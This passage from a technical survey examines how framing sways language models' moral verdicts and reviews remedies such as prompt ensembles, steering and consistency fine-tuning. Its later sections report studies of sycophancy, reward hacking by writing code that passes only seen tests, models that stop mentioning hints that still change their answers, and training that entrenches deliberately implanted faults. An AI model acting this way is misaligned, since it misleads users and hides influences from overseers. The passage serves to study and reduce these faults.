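The variance of the sum of the K errors consists of K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of rs², and averaging divides this total by K². Averaging K prompts therefore reduces the error variance as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent prompts. With r = 0.5, ten prompts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones and twenty to about 1.9. Adding more prompts can never raise this number above 1/r, which here is 2. If s is 20 points, ten such prompts reduce the typical error to about 15 points, whereas ten independent ones would reduce it to about 6.

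The errors are correlated because the prompts share a framing. Ten paraphrases of "opening the gate keeps 600 homes dry" all draw attention to the dry homes, so the answers will tend to err in the same direction. The same problem arises if a chatbot rewords a user's question ten times before answering. Every version keeps the user's framing unless the software also works out how many homes flood and uses that number in some versions instead.

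Spreading prompts across framings is worthwhile when prompts that share a framing tend to make the same errors. Suppose the errors of any two prompts with the same framing have a correlation of 0.5, and errors are independent across framings. Two prompts from each of five framings are then as informative as 6.7 independent prompts, while ten prompts from a single framing are only as informative as 1.8.

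Evidence from tasks with right answers suggests that r is often large:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel on all three datasets.
- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, and estimated that they were worth 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt added less than a new family.
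- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5. Changing the prompt style, the model family or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

Repeating the same prompt helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were typically worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most repetitive model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised their value from 1.116 to 1.123 independent ratings. Repetition averages out retest noise but not the effect of the wording, which is the same in every repeat.

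These correlations may not hold for moral questions, where they would also be harder to measure. A researcher can compare answers across prompts, but without an answer key can't tell whether the prompts agree because they are all right or because they share an error.

### Choosing the mixture

However large the ensemble, someone still has to decide which wordings should count and how much. Suppose the model approves of opening the gate 80% of the time when the prompt gives the number of dry homes and 20% of the time when it gives the number of flooded ones. An equal mix gives 50%. If eight of every ten prompts use dry homes, the average is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68%, and if only two do, it is 32%. Adding prompts in the same proportions only makes those estimates more precise. A paraphrase generator that happens to produce one framing more often can therefore determine the verdict without anyone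 noticing.

Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst is responsible for the weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. They say that natural weights would require a model of how a typical user asks questions, which is hard to build.

A developer with records of real conversations could weight prompts by how often users choose each wording. If 70% of users mention dry homes, giving those prompts 70% of the weight predicts how often the model will tell users to open the gate. But being common doesn't make a wording fair. If a campaign taught people to talk about flooded homes, the weighted answer would change even though the river and the houses had not. These weights are therefore better for forecasting what users will hear than for judging whether to open the gate.

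Averaging answers within each type of framing, and then across types, prevents a framing from counting more because it has more paraphrases. The result still depends on how the researcher divides the wordings into types. If "homes stay dry" and "families stay safe" each give 80% and "homes flood" gives 20%, the average is 50% when the first two count as one type and 60% when they count as two. Grouping the wordings before seeing any answers at least stops the researcher from choosing the groups to suit the result.

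A worst-case rule uses the mix of framings that gives the lowest approval. Since an average can't be lower than its lowest part, that mix puts all the weight on the framing with the least approval, which here gives 20%. The council would open the gate only if this figure were above 50%. This makes sense if wrongly flooding the smaller district is much worse than wrongly leaving the gate shut. If the reverse is true, the cautious figure is the highest approval, 80%. The rule also becomes stricter as the researcher adds framings, because another framing can lower the minimum but never raise it.

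For a general measure of a model's judgment, giving each type of framing equal weight is probably the most defensible starting point, provided the researcher also reports the results under other weightings. If the verdict changes between reasonable weightings, the model has no stable verdict on the case.

### Reporting a mean, a range or no verdict

A mean is useful for comparing models or tracking one over time, as long as the mixture stays the same. It is a poor basis for advice on a single case, because a mean of 50% could come from any row of the table of approval rates above. Averages can also look more orderly than the answers behind them, as they did in *Do large language models rank moral values?*.

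Reporting a range, such as "20% to 80%, depending on the framing", shows the disagreement directly. Each endpoint should be the average of many answers under one type of framing, so that noise doesn't widen the range. Ranges from different ensembles aren't comparable unless they cover the same framings, since trying more framings usually widens the range.

The software could also abstain unless every framing produces the same verdict. This protects users from verdicts that depend on how they phrase a question, but the software would answer fewer questions. If each framing independently produced the model's usual verdict in 90% of cases, five framings would all produce it in 59% of cases and ten in 35%. Abstentions would probably be more common in some subjects than in others. Elkins and Chun found that the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates averaged about 0.64 on financial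 and business dilemmas and 0.36 on medical ones, though they had only two dilemmas per subject.

Abstaining because answers to different prompts disagree is different from letting the model refuse. GPT-4o's refusals depended on the wording as much as its verdicts did, so it would be a mistake to treat them as caution about a hard case. MoralChoice assigns 50% to any form that gets no valid answer, so a model that refused every form would get the same scores as one that was evenly split on all of them. Researchers should count refusals separately and have people check the count, because Elkins and Chun found that a language model labelling the answers tended to label refusals and hedges as verdicts.

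When a council asks whether to open its floodgate, the most useful reply would often give the range of the model's answers and abstain from a single verdict. For example, the council could be told that the model's answers usually favour opening the gate when the prompt describes the homes that stay dry, but usually oppose it when the prompt describes the homes that flood.

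## Instructions, reasoning and steering at answer time

Averages and ranges only describe a model's answers. A developer can try to make each answer depend less on framing, without retraining the model, by telling it to ignore the framing, having it reason before it gives a verdict, or editing its internal activations while it reads the question. Published tests of the first two methods have produced sharply conflicting results, partly because some of the tests probably measured something besides framing.

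### Telling the judge to disregard the framing

Judges use this remedy when they tell jurors to disregard evidence they should not have heard. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which such evidence still influenced jurors despite the instruction. The effect was about as large as a rise in the conviction rate from 50% to between 65% and 72%.

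Chun and Elkins, who also ran the negation audit, then gave eight language models a similar test. The models decided loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priorities under explicit rules. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, and the rule requires 680. One version of the file includes a vivid story of housing insecurity and danger, and another a passage of similar length on a subject such as a botanical garden. Across nine such cases, the emotional stories changed approval by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4).

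In a relevance control, the applicant's score rises to 700 and the right answer changes. The models passed 82.2% of these tests. Most failures came from two grade appeals where it was unclear what counted as adequate documentation.

The instruction to ignore the story seems to have done very little, because the story's effect was just as negligible when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction. With no bias to remove, the experiment can't show that such instructions work. The story more likely had little effect because the rules settled the question. A council deciding whether to open a floodgate has no rule like the 680 threshold, so a model that ignores a hardship story in a loan file may still respond to the number of dry homes.

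### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared this mode with instant answers from the same five models on 100 moral scenarios, asking each question three times. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases:

| Model | Pairs with matching verdicts, instant | Pairs with matching verdicts, thinking | Average reasoning tokens |
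|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 532 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2,639 |

Thinking didn't improve any of these scores, but they were already nearly perfect. Ten pairs are too few to show that a model is robust, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). Madur gives intervals of roughly 20 percentage points either side. The pairs also tested paraphrase, which usually influences judgments less than a framing that stresses one side of a dilemma.

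The thinking modes differed greatly between models. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote about 80 times as much. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed minimal reasoning. Switching modes changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen.

Madur also changed details such as race, age, occupation and criminal history in ten further scenarios, with three versions of each. Thinking reduced the number of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini had one with or without thinking. Madur calls this a substantial reduction, but the difference is only one or two scenarios for each model that improved, and some of the details, such as criminal history, could be morally relevant to some decisions.

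The content of a model's reasoning also seems to matter. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts on eight models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put it down if you tell him to. In the second, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to both questions leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and they call answering "yes" to both questions action bias.

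Without any special prompt, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. (Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to provoke it. The average was about 30% on these, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the pool.) The four prompts had different effects:

- Reasoning step by step reduced average omission bias.
- Stating a moral principle and then applying it also reduced it.
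- Giving a tentative answer and then arguing against it increased it.
- Imagining the mirror-image version of the dilemma increased it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that models lean towards inaction when uncertain, and that reasoning after a first answer tends to rationalise that answer. This explanation fits the third prompt better than the fourth, which doesn't ask for a first answer. The mirror image may have confused the models about which question to answer.

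The two successful prompts increased the share of consistent pairs, but they also increased action bias. Suppose a model shows omission bias on 30 of 100 pairs and action bias on 5. If a prompt changes these figures to 15 and 15, omission bias halves, but consistent pairs rise only from 65 to 70. "No" also means inaction in both versions of every dilemma, so a prompt that only weakened a bias toward the word "no" would look equally successful.

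Writing out the opposite framing may work better than imagining it. In *DeFrame* (2026), the model answers, rewrites the question in the opposite framing, uses both versions to draw up guidelines and then revises its answer. The guidelines concern fairness, so it is unclear whether the procedure would help with moral dilemmas.

### The FRAGILE benchmark

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, report that instructions and reasoning make models much more sensitive to framing. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 cases drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court decisions and conflicts between social roles. Each case offers two options, and language models rewrote the cases in three ways:

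- Value-laden narration stresses one value throughout the scenario. "A post with harmful ideology" can become "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- Time horizon describes one option by its effects this week and the other by its effects in the long run.
- Vividness turns an option into a scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The rewrites favour whichever option the model had originally rejected, so the flip rates measure a deliberate push against its first answer. Hwang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are much smaller than current leading models. They took the majority of ten sampled answers as the verdict, and compared the framings with ordinary paraphrases:

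| Framing | Flip rate across the three models | Flip rate for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Time horizon | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vividness | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Across all three framings, Llama's verdicts flipped in 28.6% of cases, Mistral's in 21.9% and Qwen's in 32.3%. Paraphrasing alone would produce much of this flipping, and vividness had no clear effect of its own. On the moral dilemmas alone, Qwen was the only model for which changing the time horizon flipped more verdicts than paraphrasing did.

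Some rewrites also changed the case. In one that Hwang and colleagues present as an example with a perfect quality score, a plan to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes a different plan, to fund its "enduring needs". Time-horizon rewrites flipped between 55% and 79% of triage verdicts, but a good judge should respond to when a treatment takes effect, because that is medically relevant. Calling an ideology "harmful" also makes a claim about it, which the rewrite drops.

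### Why instructions seemed to raise flips to 50%

When Hwang and colleagues told the models to evaluate the options objectively, the overall flip rates rose to 50.7%, 52.3% and 53.1%. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its flip rate was 58.3%. They conclude that these remedies amplify framing effects.

A flip rate near 50% could also mean that the answers had become nearly random, since two unrelated coin tosses differ half the time. Nearly random answers would produce about the same rate for every framing, and the rates under the instruction were similar for all of them, including the weakest. Vividness flipped 8.6% of Mistral's verdicts without the instruction and 48.7% with it, and there is no obvious reason why a request for objectivity would make vivid wording more than five times as powerful.

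The measured flip rate also depends on which answers serve as the baseline. Suppose an instruction changes a model's verdict on 45 of 100 unframed cases, and framing then changes none. Comparing the framed answers with the model's original answers, given without the instruction, would produce a flip rate of 45%, all of it due to the instruction. Comparing them with the model's answers to the unframed cases under the same instruction would produce a rate of 0%.

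Hwang and colleagues don't clearly state which comparison they made. According to their statistical appendix, the prompts shifted the baseline answers, which suggests that they asked the baseline questions again with the prompts added. The kinds of flip also suggest this. Under the instruction, 28.3% of Mistral's cases flipped even though the answer probabilities had hardly moved, compared with 1.1% without it. Such a small change can reverse a verdict only if the model is close to undecided under both versions. Mistral seems to have rarely been undecided without the instruction, so the instruction probably changed its baseline answers too.

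The way they collected answers could have added to the noise. The models had to reply with a single token, and the prompt allowed them to answer "tie", but the analysis discarded everything except A and B. A model asked to be objective might choose "tie" more often, or start a sentence instead of giving a letter, leaving few valid votes to form a majority. When the models reasoned first, they had 150 tokens, perhaps 110 words, and may have run out before reaching a verdict. The simplest check would be to ask the model the same unframed question twice under each instruction. If about half the verdicts still changed, the 50% would be retest noise.

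Results from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also call for caution. It flipped its judgment on 86.1% of cases when no remedy was applied, and on 86.4% when only vividness changed. Vividness is a weak framing, so a rate this far above chance could come from a mistake in matching the option letters between versions.

In the same study, a sentence in the system message telling the model to rely on its values reduced the flip rates to 20.8%, 21.0% and 22.0%. Placing the sentence before or after the question instead changed the overall rates by between −5.4 and +2.1 points.

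### Why tests of reasoning disagree

The negation audit and the Reddit results suggested that reasoning helps a model more with parsing a question than with deciding a close case. The loan files in Chun and Elkins's study contained no close cases, because the rules already gave an answer. Chun and Elkins found that DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned the emotional story and explicitly rejected it every time.

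An open dilemma gives the model no such rule, so its reasoning has to start from the considerations in the text. If the text describes a post as a contested idea, the model may reason at length about free expression without considering harm. Having the model state a principle first could help by supplying a consideration that doesn't come from the framing. But the model chooses the principle after reading the framed case, so it may choose a different one for each version.

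### How VALIGN works

Hwang and colleagues' remedy, VALIGN, changes both the prompt and the model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. It works at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and has three stages.

1. **Find a value direction.** The model reads a system message telling it to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its "core values" guide its judgment. It also reads a question about what criteria or values it bases its decisions on. VALIGN takes the hidden state at the last token, removes variation due to style and scales the result to length 1. Call this vector w.
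2. **Find the framing-sensitive directions.** For each case, VALIGN subtracts the hidden state for the original text from the hidden state for a version with changed vividness or time horizon. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most, then picks out the four main directions of change, v₁ to v₄.
3. **Edit the hidden state when the model answers.** VALIGN adds the same system message to the prompt, adds a multiple of w to the hidden state h, and removes whatever part of the result lies along the four framing directions.

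In symbols, with α setting the strength of the push towards w:

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

Suppose, for simplicity, that a hidden state has only two numbers. The original text gives (3, 2), a vivid version gives (5, 2), and the framing direction is (1, 0). Adding the value direction w = (0, 1) with α = 1 gives (3, 3) and (5, 3), which are still 2 apart. Removing the framing direction then turns both into (0, 3). But if the first number also encoded how urgently a patient needed treatment, that information would be lost too.

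VALIGN reduced the flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. The values sentence alone lowered Qwen's rate to 22.0%, nearly all of the improvement. The hidden-state edits made a large difference only for Llama.

### Removal or imposition

For Llama, Hwang and colleagues also switched off one part of VALIGN at a time. Without the value direction, flips from value-laden narration rose from 12.8% to 28.7%, while flips from the other two framings hardly changed. When they left out the step that removes framing directions, flips from time horizon rose to 45.6%, well above the 30.2% with no remedy. So the removal step reduced flips from the kinds of framing used to build it, and the value direction accounted for most of the drop in flips from value-laden narration.

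Steering adds the same value direction in every case, which is a reason to suspect that it imposes a verdict rather than removing the framing bias. Suppose a judge's log-odds for opening the floodgate are +1 under one framing and −1 under another, so the verdict flips. Adding 3 to both gives +4 and +2. The judge now approves under both framings, but the gap in log-odds is unchanged. The probabilities do move closer together, from 73% and 27% to 98% and 88%, so a smaller gap in probability doesn't prove that the bias has gone. The later layers of a real model could treat the added vector in more complicated ways, but adding a constant can make verdicts stable without removing the bias.

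The meaning of VALIGN's flip rate also depends on the baseline. If Hwang and colleagues compared VALIGN's answers with each model's original verdicts on the unframed questions, a low flip rate would mean that VALIGN mostly preserved those verdicts. It seems more likely that they asked the unframed questions again with VALIGN on. In that case, a model that gave every case the same answer would have a flip rate of 0%, the best possible score.

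Their appendix reports accuracy on two sources that have answer keys, which gives some indication of how often the stable answers were correct. On role conflicts, where the model should follow the stronger obligation, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy on framed cases by between 1.2 and 16.5 points. It lowered Llama's by between 4.9 and 14.3 points and Mistral's by 18.8 points under value-laden narration, to 42.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the injected values may conflict with what the task requires, which would be imposition.

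On triage, VALIGN raised accuracy in every comparison, but only to between 45.8% and 54.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Llama scored exactly 50.0% under both framings tested. A model that always chose the same letter would get that score if every case appeared with its options in both orders, but guessing could produce it too. Comparing Llama's answers before and after swapping the options would show whether it always chose the same letter.

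A further test would be to rebuild the value direction from differently worded questions about the model's values. VALIGN's stable answers should not change. If they do, they depend on the wording of those questions.

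## Fine-tuning a model to answer consistently

VALIGN has to alter a model's hidden state every time the model answers a question. Consistency fine-tuning instead changes the model itself through further training, which rewards it for giving the same answer however a question is presented. Users can then question the model as usual.

Most of the evidence comes from factual multiple-choice questions with an added misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". Deleting the hint leaves a clean prompt, and the model learns to answer the hinted prompt as it would the clean one. Moral questions often have no clean version. Any description of the floodgate decision has to choose which homes to count and how to word the count, and neither count is obviously the undistorted one. The experiments are a useful guide to what this training does to a model, but applying them to moral judgments is mostly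 extrapolation.

### Four training objectives

Training changes a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behavior is from what the developer wants. The main methods differ in what they compare across framings. In the formulas, x₀ is the reference framing, whose answer the other framings have to match, x is another framing of the same case, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to framing x.

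Bias-augmented consistency training compares the words of the answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The developer puts the reference framing to the original model, records its answer y, and trains the model to write the same text in response to the other framings:

loss = −Σ log p(y | x), summed over the framings other than x₀

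If the model gives the reference answer with probability 0.3 under some framing, that framing adds 1.20 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

Activation consistency training compares the model's activations (its hidden states) as it reads the question. The loss comes from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*:

loss = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖² over layers and tokens

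Here h(x) denotes the activations of the model being trained when given framing x, and h₀(x₀) denotes the original model's activations for the reference framing. The prompts usually differ in length, so the loss covers only the tokens they share at the end. This suits a hint placed before an unchanged question. If a reframing rewrites the last sentence, the two prompts may share little more than the end-of-prompt marker.

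A symmetric divergence compares the answer probabilities without making either framing the reference. If the model says yes with probability p under one framing and q under the other, then:

loss = ½[KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is half the gap in probability times the gap in log-odds. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, the loss is ½ × 0.4 × 1.69, or 0.34.

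Rate matching compares only how often the model gives a certain kind of answer. It is the method of Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They sample many answers to each framing and compute the share that have some property, such as approving of the act. Each answer to framing x then earns a reward:

reward = −(p_x − p_ref)(T − p_x)

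Here p_x is the rate under framing x, p_ref is the rate under the reference framing, and T is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model approves 70% of the time under framing x and 30% of the time under the reference. Then:

- an approving answer earns −(0.7 − 0.3)(1 − 0.7) = −0.12
- an opposing answer earns −(0.7 − 0.3)(0 − 0.7) = +0.28

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded answers more likely, so approval falls. The rewards average to zero (0.7 × −0.12 + 0.3 × 0.28), so only the difference between the two kinds of answer matters. The rewards shrink to −0.10 and +0.10 when approval reaches 50%, and both are zero at 30%.

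Imran and colleagues compute the rates for each question separately. If a developer matched only the average approval across all cases, the model could still have opposite framing effects on different cases that cancel out in the average.

### Who decides the answer

Suppose a model approves of opening the floodgate in 30% of its answers when the text counts flooded homes and in 70% when it counts dry ones. Every one of these objectives can close the gap, but the place where it closes depends on the target:

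| What the developer trains towards | Approval under both framings afterwards |
|---|---|
| The answers to the flooded-homes text | 30% |
| The answers to the dry-homes text | 70% |
| The mean of the two rates | 50% |
| Equal probabilities, with nothing else in the loss | Anything from 0% to 100% |

These figures assume that the training works perfectly. In every row, the two framings would disagree no more often than retest noise predicts, so a consistency test can't distinguish the rows. In the first two, the developer imposed a verdict by choosing the reference framing. The mean, like the result of a prompt ensemble, depends on which framings the developer included, even though it looks more even-handed. Adding a third framing that produces 70% approval would raise the mean to 57%.

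In rate matching, the target can be the rate under one framing, the mean rate over several framings, or the lowest of those rates, so the method doesn't strictly need a clean prompt. But Imran and colleagues used a single clean reference in all their experiments, so they didn't test the versions that would suit moral questions best.

How the developer collects reference answers also matters. If the developer samples the original model's answers to the flooded-homes text at random, about 30% of them approve of opening the gate, and over many similar cases the trained model learns to approve about 30% of the time. If the developer always takes the most likely answer instead, every target answer opposes opening the gate, and approval falls towards 0% under both framings. This closes the gap between the framings but also turns a moderate leaning into near certainty.

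The reference can also move during training. The same weights process both framings, so training that lowers approval under the dry-homes text may also lower it under the flooded-homes text. Imran and colleagues describe an optional second reward that keeps the reference rate at its original value. They didn't need it, because the hint in their test pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option that nothing in the clean prompt singled out. An experiment on the floodgate case would measure the same verdict under both framings, so it would probably need the second reward.

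### When every answer becomes "yes"

With a symmetric loss, a model can get a perfect score by giving one answer to everything. This happened when Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same answer when a doctor rewords a question about a chest X-ray. In one case, the original model leaned strongly towards yes when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" and slightly towards no when asked "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions ask whether there is fluid around the lungs.

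When they trained on the symmetric divergence alone, the model learned to say "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. The gap between paraphrases almost vanished and accuracy fell to chance. They fixed this by adding a second term:

loss = ½[KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)] − log p(correct) − log q(correct)

In the added term, p(correct) and q(correct) are the probabilities that the model gives the right answer to each wording. A model that always says yes now incurs a large loss whenever the right answer is no. Training with this loss on 500 pairs of questions reduced the flip rate on 158 test questions from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, which is three more mistakes. On a second set of X-rays from a Spanish collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

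The added accuracy term requires a known right answer. An open dilemma has none, and a developer who supplied one would be deciding the dilemma. Developers could partly get around this by applying the term only to clear cases, such as the MoralChoice scenario about slowing down for a pedestrian. This would penalize a model that says yes to everything, but it wouldn't dictate the model's answers to hard cases. The model could still collapse in a subtler way, by judging clear cases normally and giving the same stock answer to every hard one.

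Training can also produce smaller trade-offs between consistency and accuracy. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that both versions lead to the same answer. On maths questions, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent, with the average standard deviation of its accuracy across three wordings falling from 26 to 20 percentage points, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B became more accurate (34.4% to 40.5%) but slightly less consistent. Only Qwen3 4B improved on both. Choi had selected questions on which the Llama model was inconsistent, so its initial consistency was bound to be low, and some of its improvement may come from that selection.

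### Resisting a user's hint

Irpan and colleagues tested the first two objectives on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong. In their training questions, a user states a preference for a wrong answer, and the model's own answer to the question without that remark serves as the reference. They then used a different set of exam questions to measure how often the models avoided sycophancy when a user suggested a wrong answer:

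| Model | Before training | After matching answers | After matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models gained between 10 and 15 points from either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the hardest to sway at the start, gained much less. Accuracy on the same exam without hints changed by at most 2.5 points, so the models hadn't become consistent by answering carelessly.

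The source of the reference answers mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written for the same kind of question, Gemini's accuracy without hints fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A model trained on another model's answers to moral questions would presumably pick up the other model's moral views as well as its skill.

Training Gemma 3 4B on the words of the answer made its activations for the hinted and clean prompts drift further apart. Training it on the activations reduced sycophancy but hardly lowered the loss on the words. A model can therefore learn to answer two prompts alike while processing them less alike than before. This doesn't prove that the hint still had an influence, because a difference in activations need not affect the verdict, but it makes matching answers weaker evidence that the influence has gone.

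Irpan and colleagues say that the method assumes a model that already behaves well on the clean prompt. Training spreads that behaviour to more prompts, so if the behaviour is bad, the model becomes consistently bad.

### When the model stops mentioning the hint

A model's reasoning before its answer sometimes shows that a hint affected it. For example, the model might write that the argument the user quoted makes option B look right. Training on whole responses discourages such remarks, because the target response was generated from a prompt without the hint and so never mentions one.

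Imran and colleagues tested whether models learn not to mention hints that still change their answers. They used either bias-augmented training or rate matching to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B to disregard one kind of hint, a plausible argument for a wrong option that the user attributes to someone else. Then they tested the models on very hard exam questions with this hint and five other kinds, including worked examples with wrong answers and a wrong answer that the model appears to have given earlier. Whenever adding a hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the response mentioned the hint.

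After bias-augmented training, both models mentioned the hint much less often, for the kind they had trained on and on average for the other five. Rate matching produced no significant fall for any of the other five, and GPT-OSS mentioned those hints more often on average than it had before. The one exception was the trained hint, which GPT-OSS mentioned less often even after rate matching. As a control, Imran and colleagues trained models on two copies of the clean prompt. Mentions stayed close to their original level, so the drop came from the consistency objective and not from fine-tuning in general.

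Chance could also explain why models mentioned the hint less often after training. Each model answered each version once, so some switches happened by chance, and a model would probably mention a hint less often when it didn't affect the answer. Suppose 30 of every 100 questions switch before training, 5 of them by chance, and 10 switch afterwards, still 5 by chance. If the model mentions the hint in 80% of real switches and 20% of chance ones, the overall rate falls from 70% to 50% even though the model conceals no more than before. The GPT-OSS results on the five untrained hints are hard to explain this way. Bias-augmented training didn't reliably reduce switching on those hints, so chance switches shouldn't have become a larger share, yet mentions still fell.

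Rate matching reduced switching less on the trained hint, but on the other five hints it reduced switching as much for Llama and more for GPT-OSS. It also needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000. However, it takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write 128 answers to each version of every question.

A town council would benefit from being told when its wording has affected a model's advice. But if training leaves the model free to mention a framing, that framing can also affect the rest of the response. If the reward depends only on whether an answer approves of opening the gate, the approval rate could be 50% under each framing while the advice still focuses on whichever homes the council mentioned. Refusals could also become more common under one framing. Imran and colleagues outline an extension that would deal with refusals by matching the rate of each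 kind of answer separately. A developer could use it to match the rates of "required", "optional", "forbidden" and no answer.

### Flaws that training strengthens

If the reference answers contain a fault, consistency training may spread it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models they had deliberately made faulty. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained each to show one of four faults, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were the methods that match answers and activations. In the other five, the model produces its own training answers, for example by revising a draft or by keeping the answer it is most confident in.

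Reward hacking fell more often than sycophancy. Reward hacking means exploiting how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that passes only the tests the model has seen. It fell in 63% of runs. Matching answers and matching activations lowered it most reliably, by 49 and 55 percentage points on average. Sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 25% of runs and usually got worse. Matching activations raised it by 19 points on average and matching answers by 10, though the latter result varied too much between runs to be statistically reliable.

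This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models each study started with. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary chatbots, whose answers to clean prompts are mostly free of sycophancy. The faulty models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so using those answers as the reference trained them to be sycophantic. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points on average in Llama models that hadn't had chatbot training, and had almost no net effect on those that had.

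Africa and Mani also prove that when a method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a fault becomes more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and rarer if they are less likely to. For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method keeps the best of three. If sycophantic answers always outscore non-sycophantic ones, the chance of keeping a sycophantic answer is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they always score lower, the chance is 0.4³, or 6%.

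They found that the condition explains little of their experimental results. The score was usually only weakly related to the fault, and methods that kept the first answer without any selection often had effects just as large. They think the main cause is that the model's self-generated training answers differ as a whole from its usual ones. As part of the evidence, they ran a control that trained models on their own most likely answers, with no consistency check. Reward hacking fell by about 7 points, while sycophancy hardly changed, which suggests that the selecting and revising steps made sycophancy worse.

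They also suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens those that take the same form everywhere. Reward hacks in their data varied widely, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. If this is right, training for agreement between wordings would leave some moral biases in place or reinforce them, such as a bias towards doing nothing that affects every wording of the floodgate question in the same direction.

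The training also increased models' compliance with harmful requests. Scores on a test of this compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. Other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the consistency objective may not have caused all of the increase.

### Whether trained models still follow good hints

A model that ignored everything a user adds would answer consistently, but it would be useless. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) therefore tested hints that name the right answer as well as hints that name a wrong one. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four methods: rate matching, matching answers, matching activations, and matching which parts of the prompt the model attends to.

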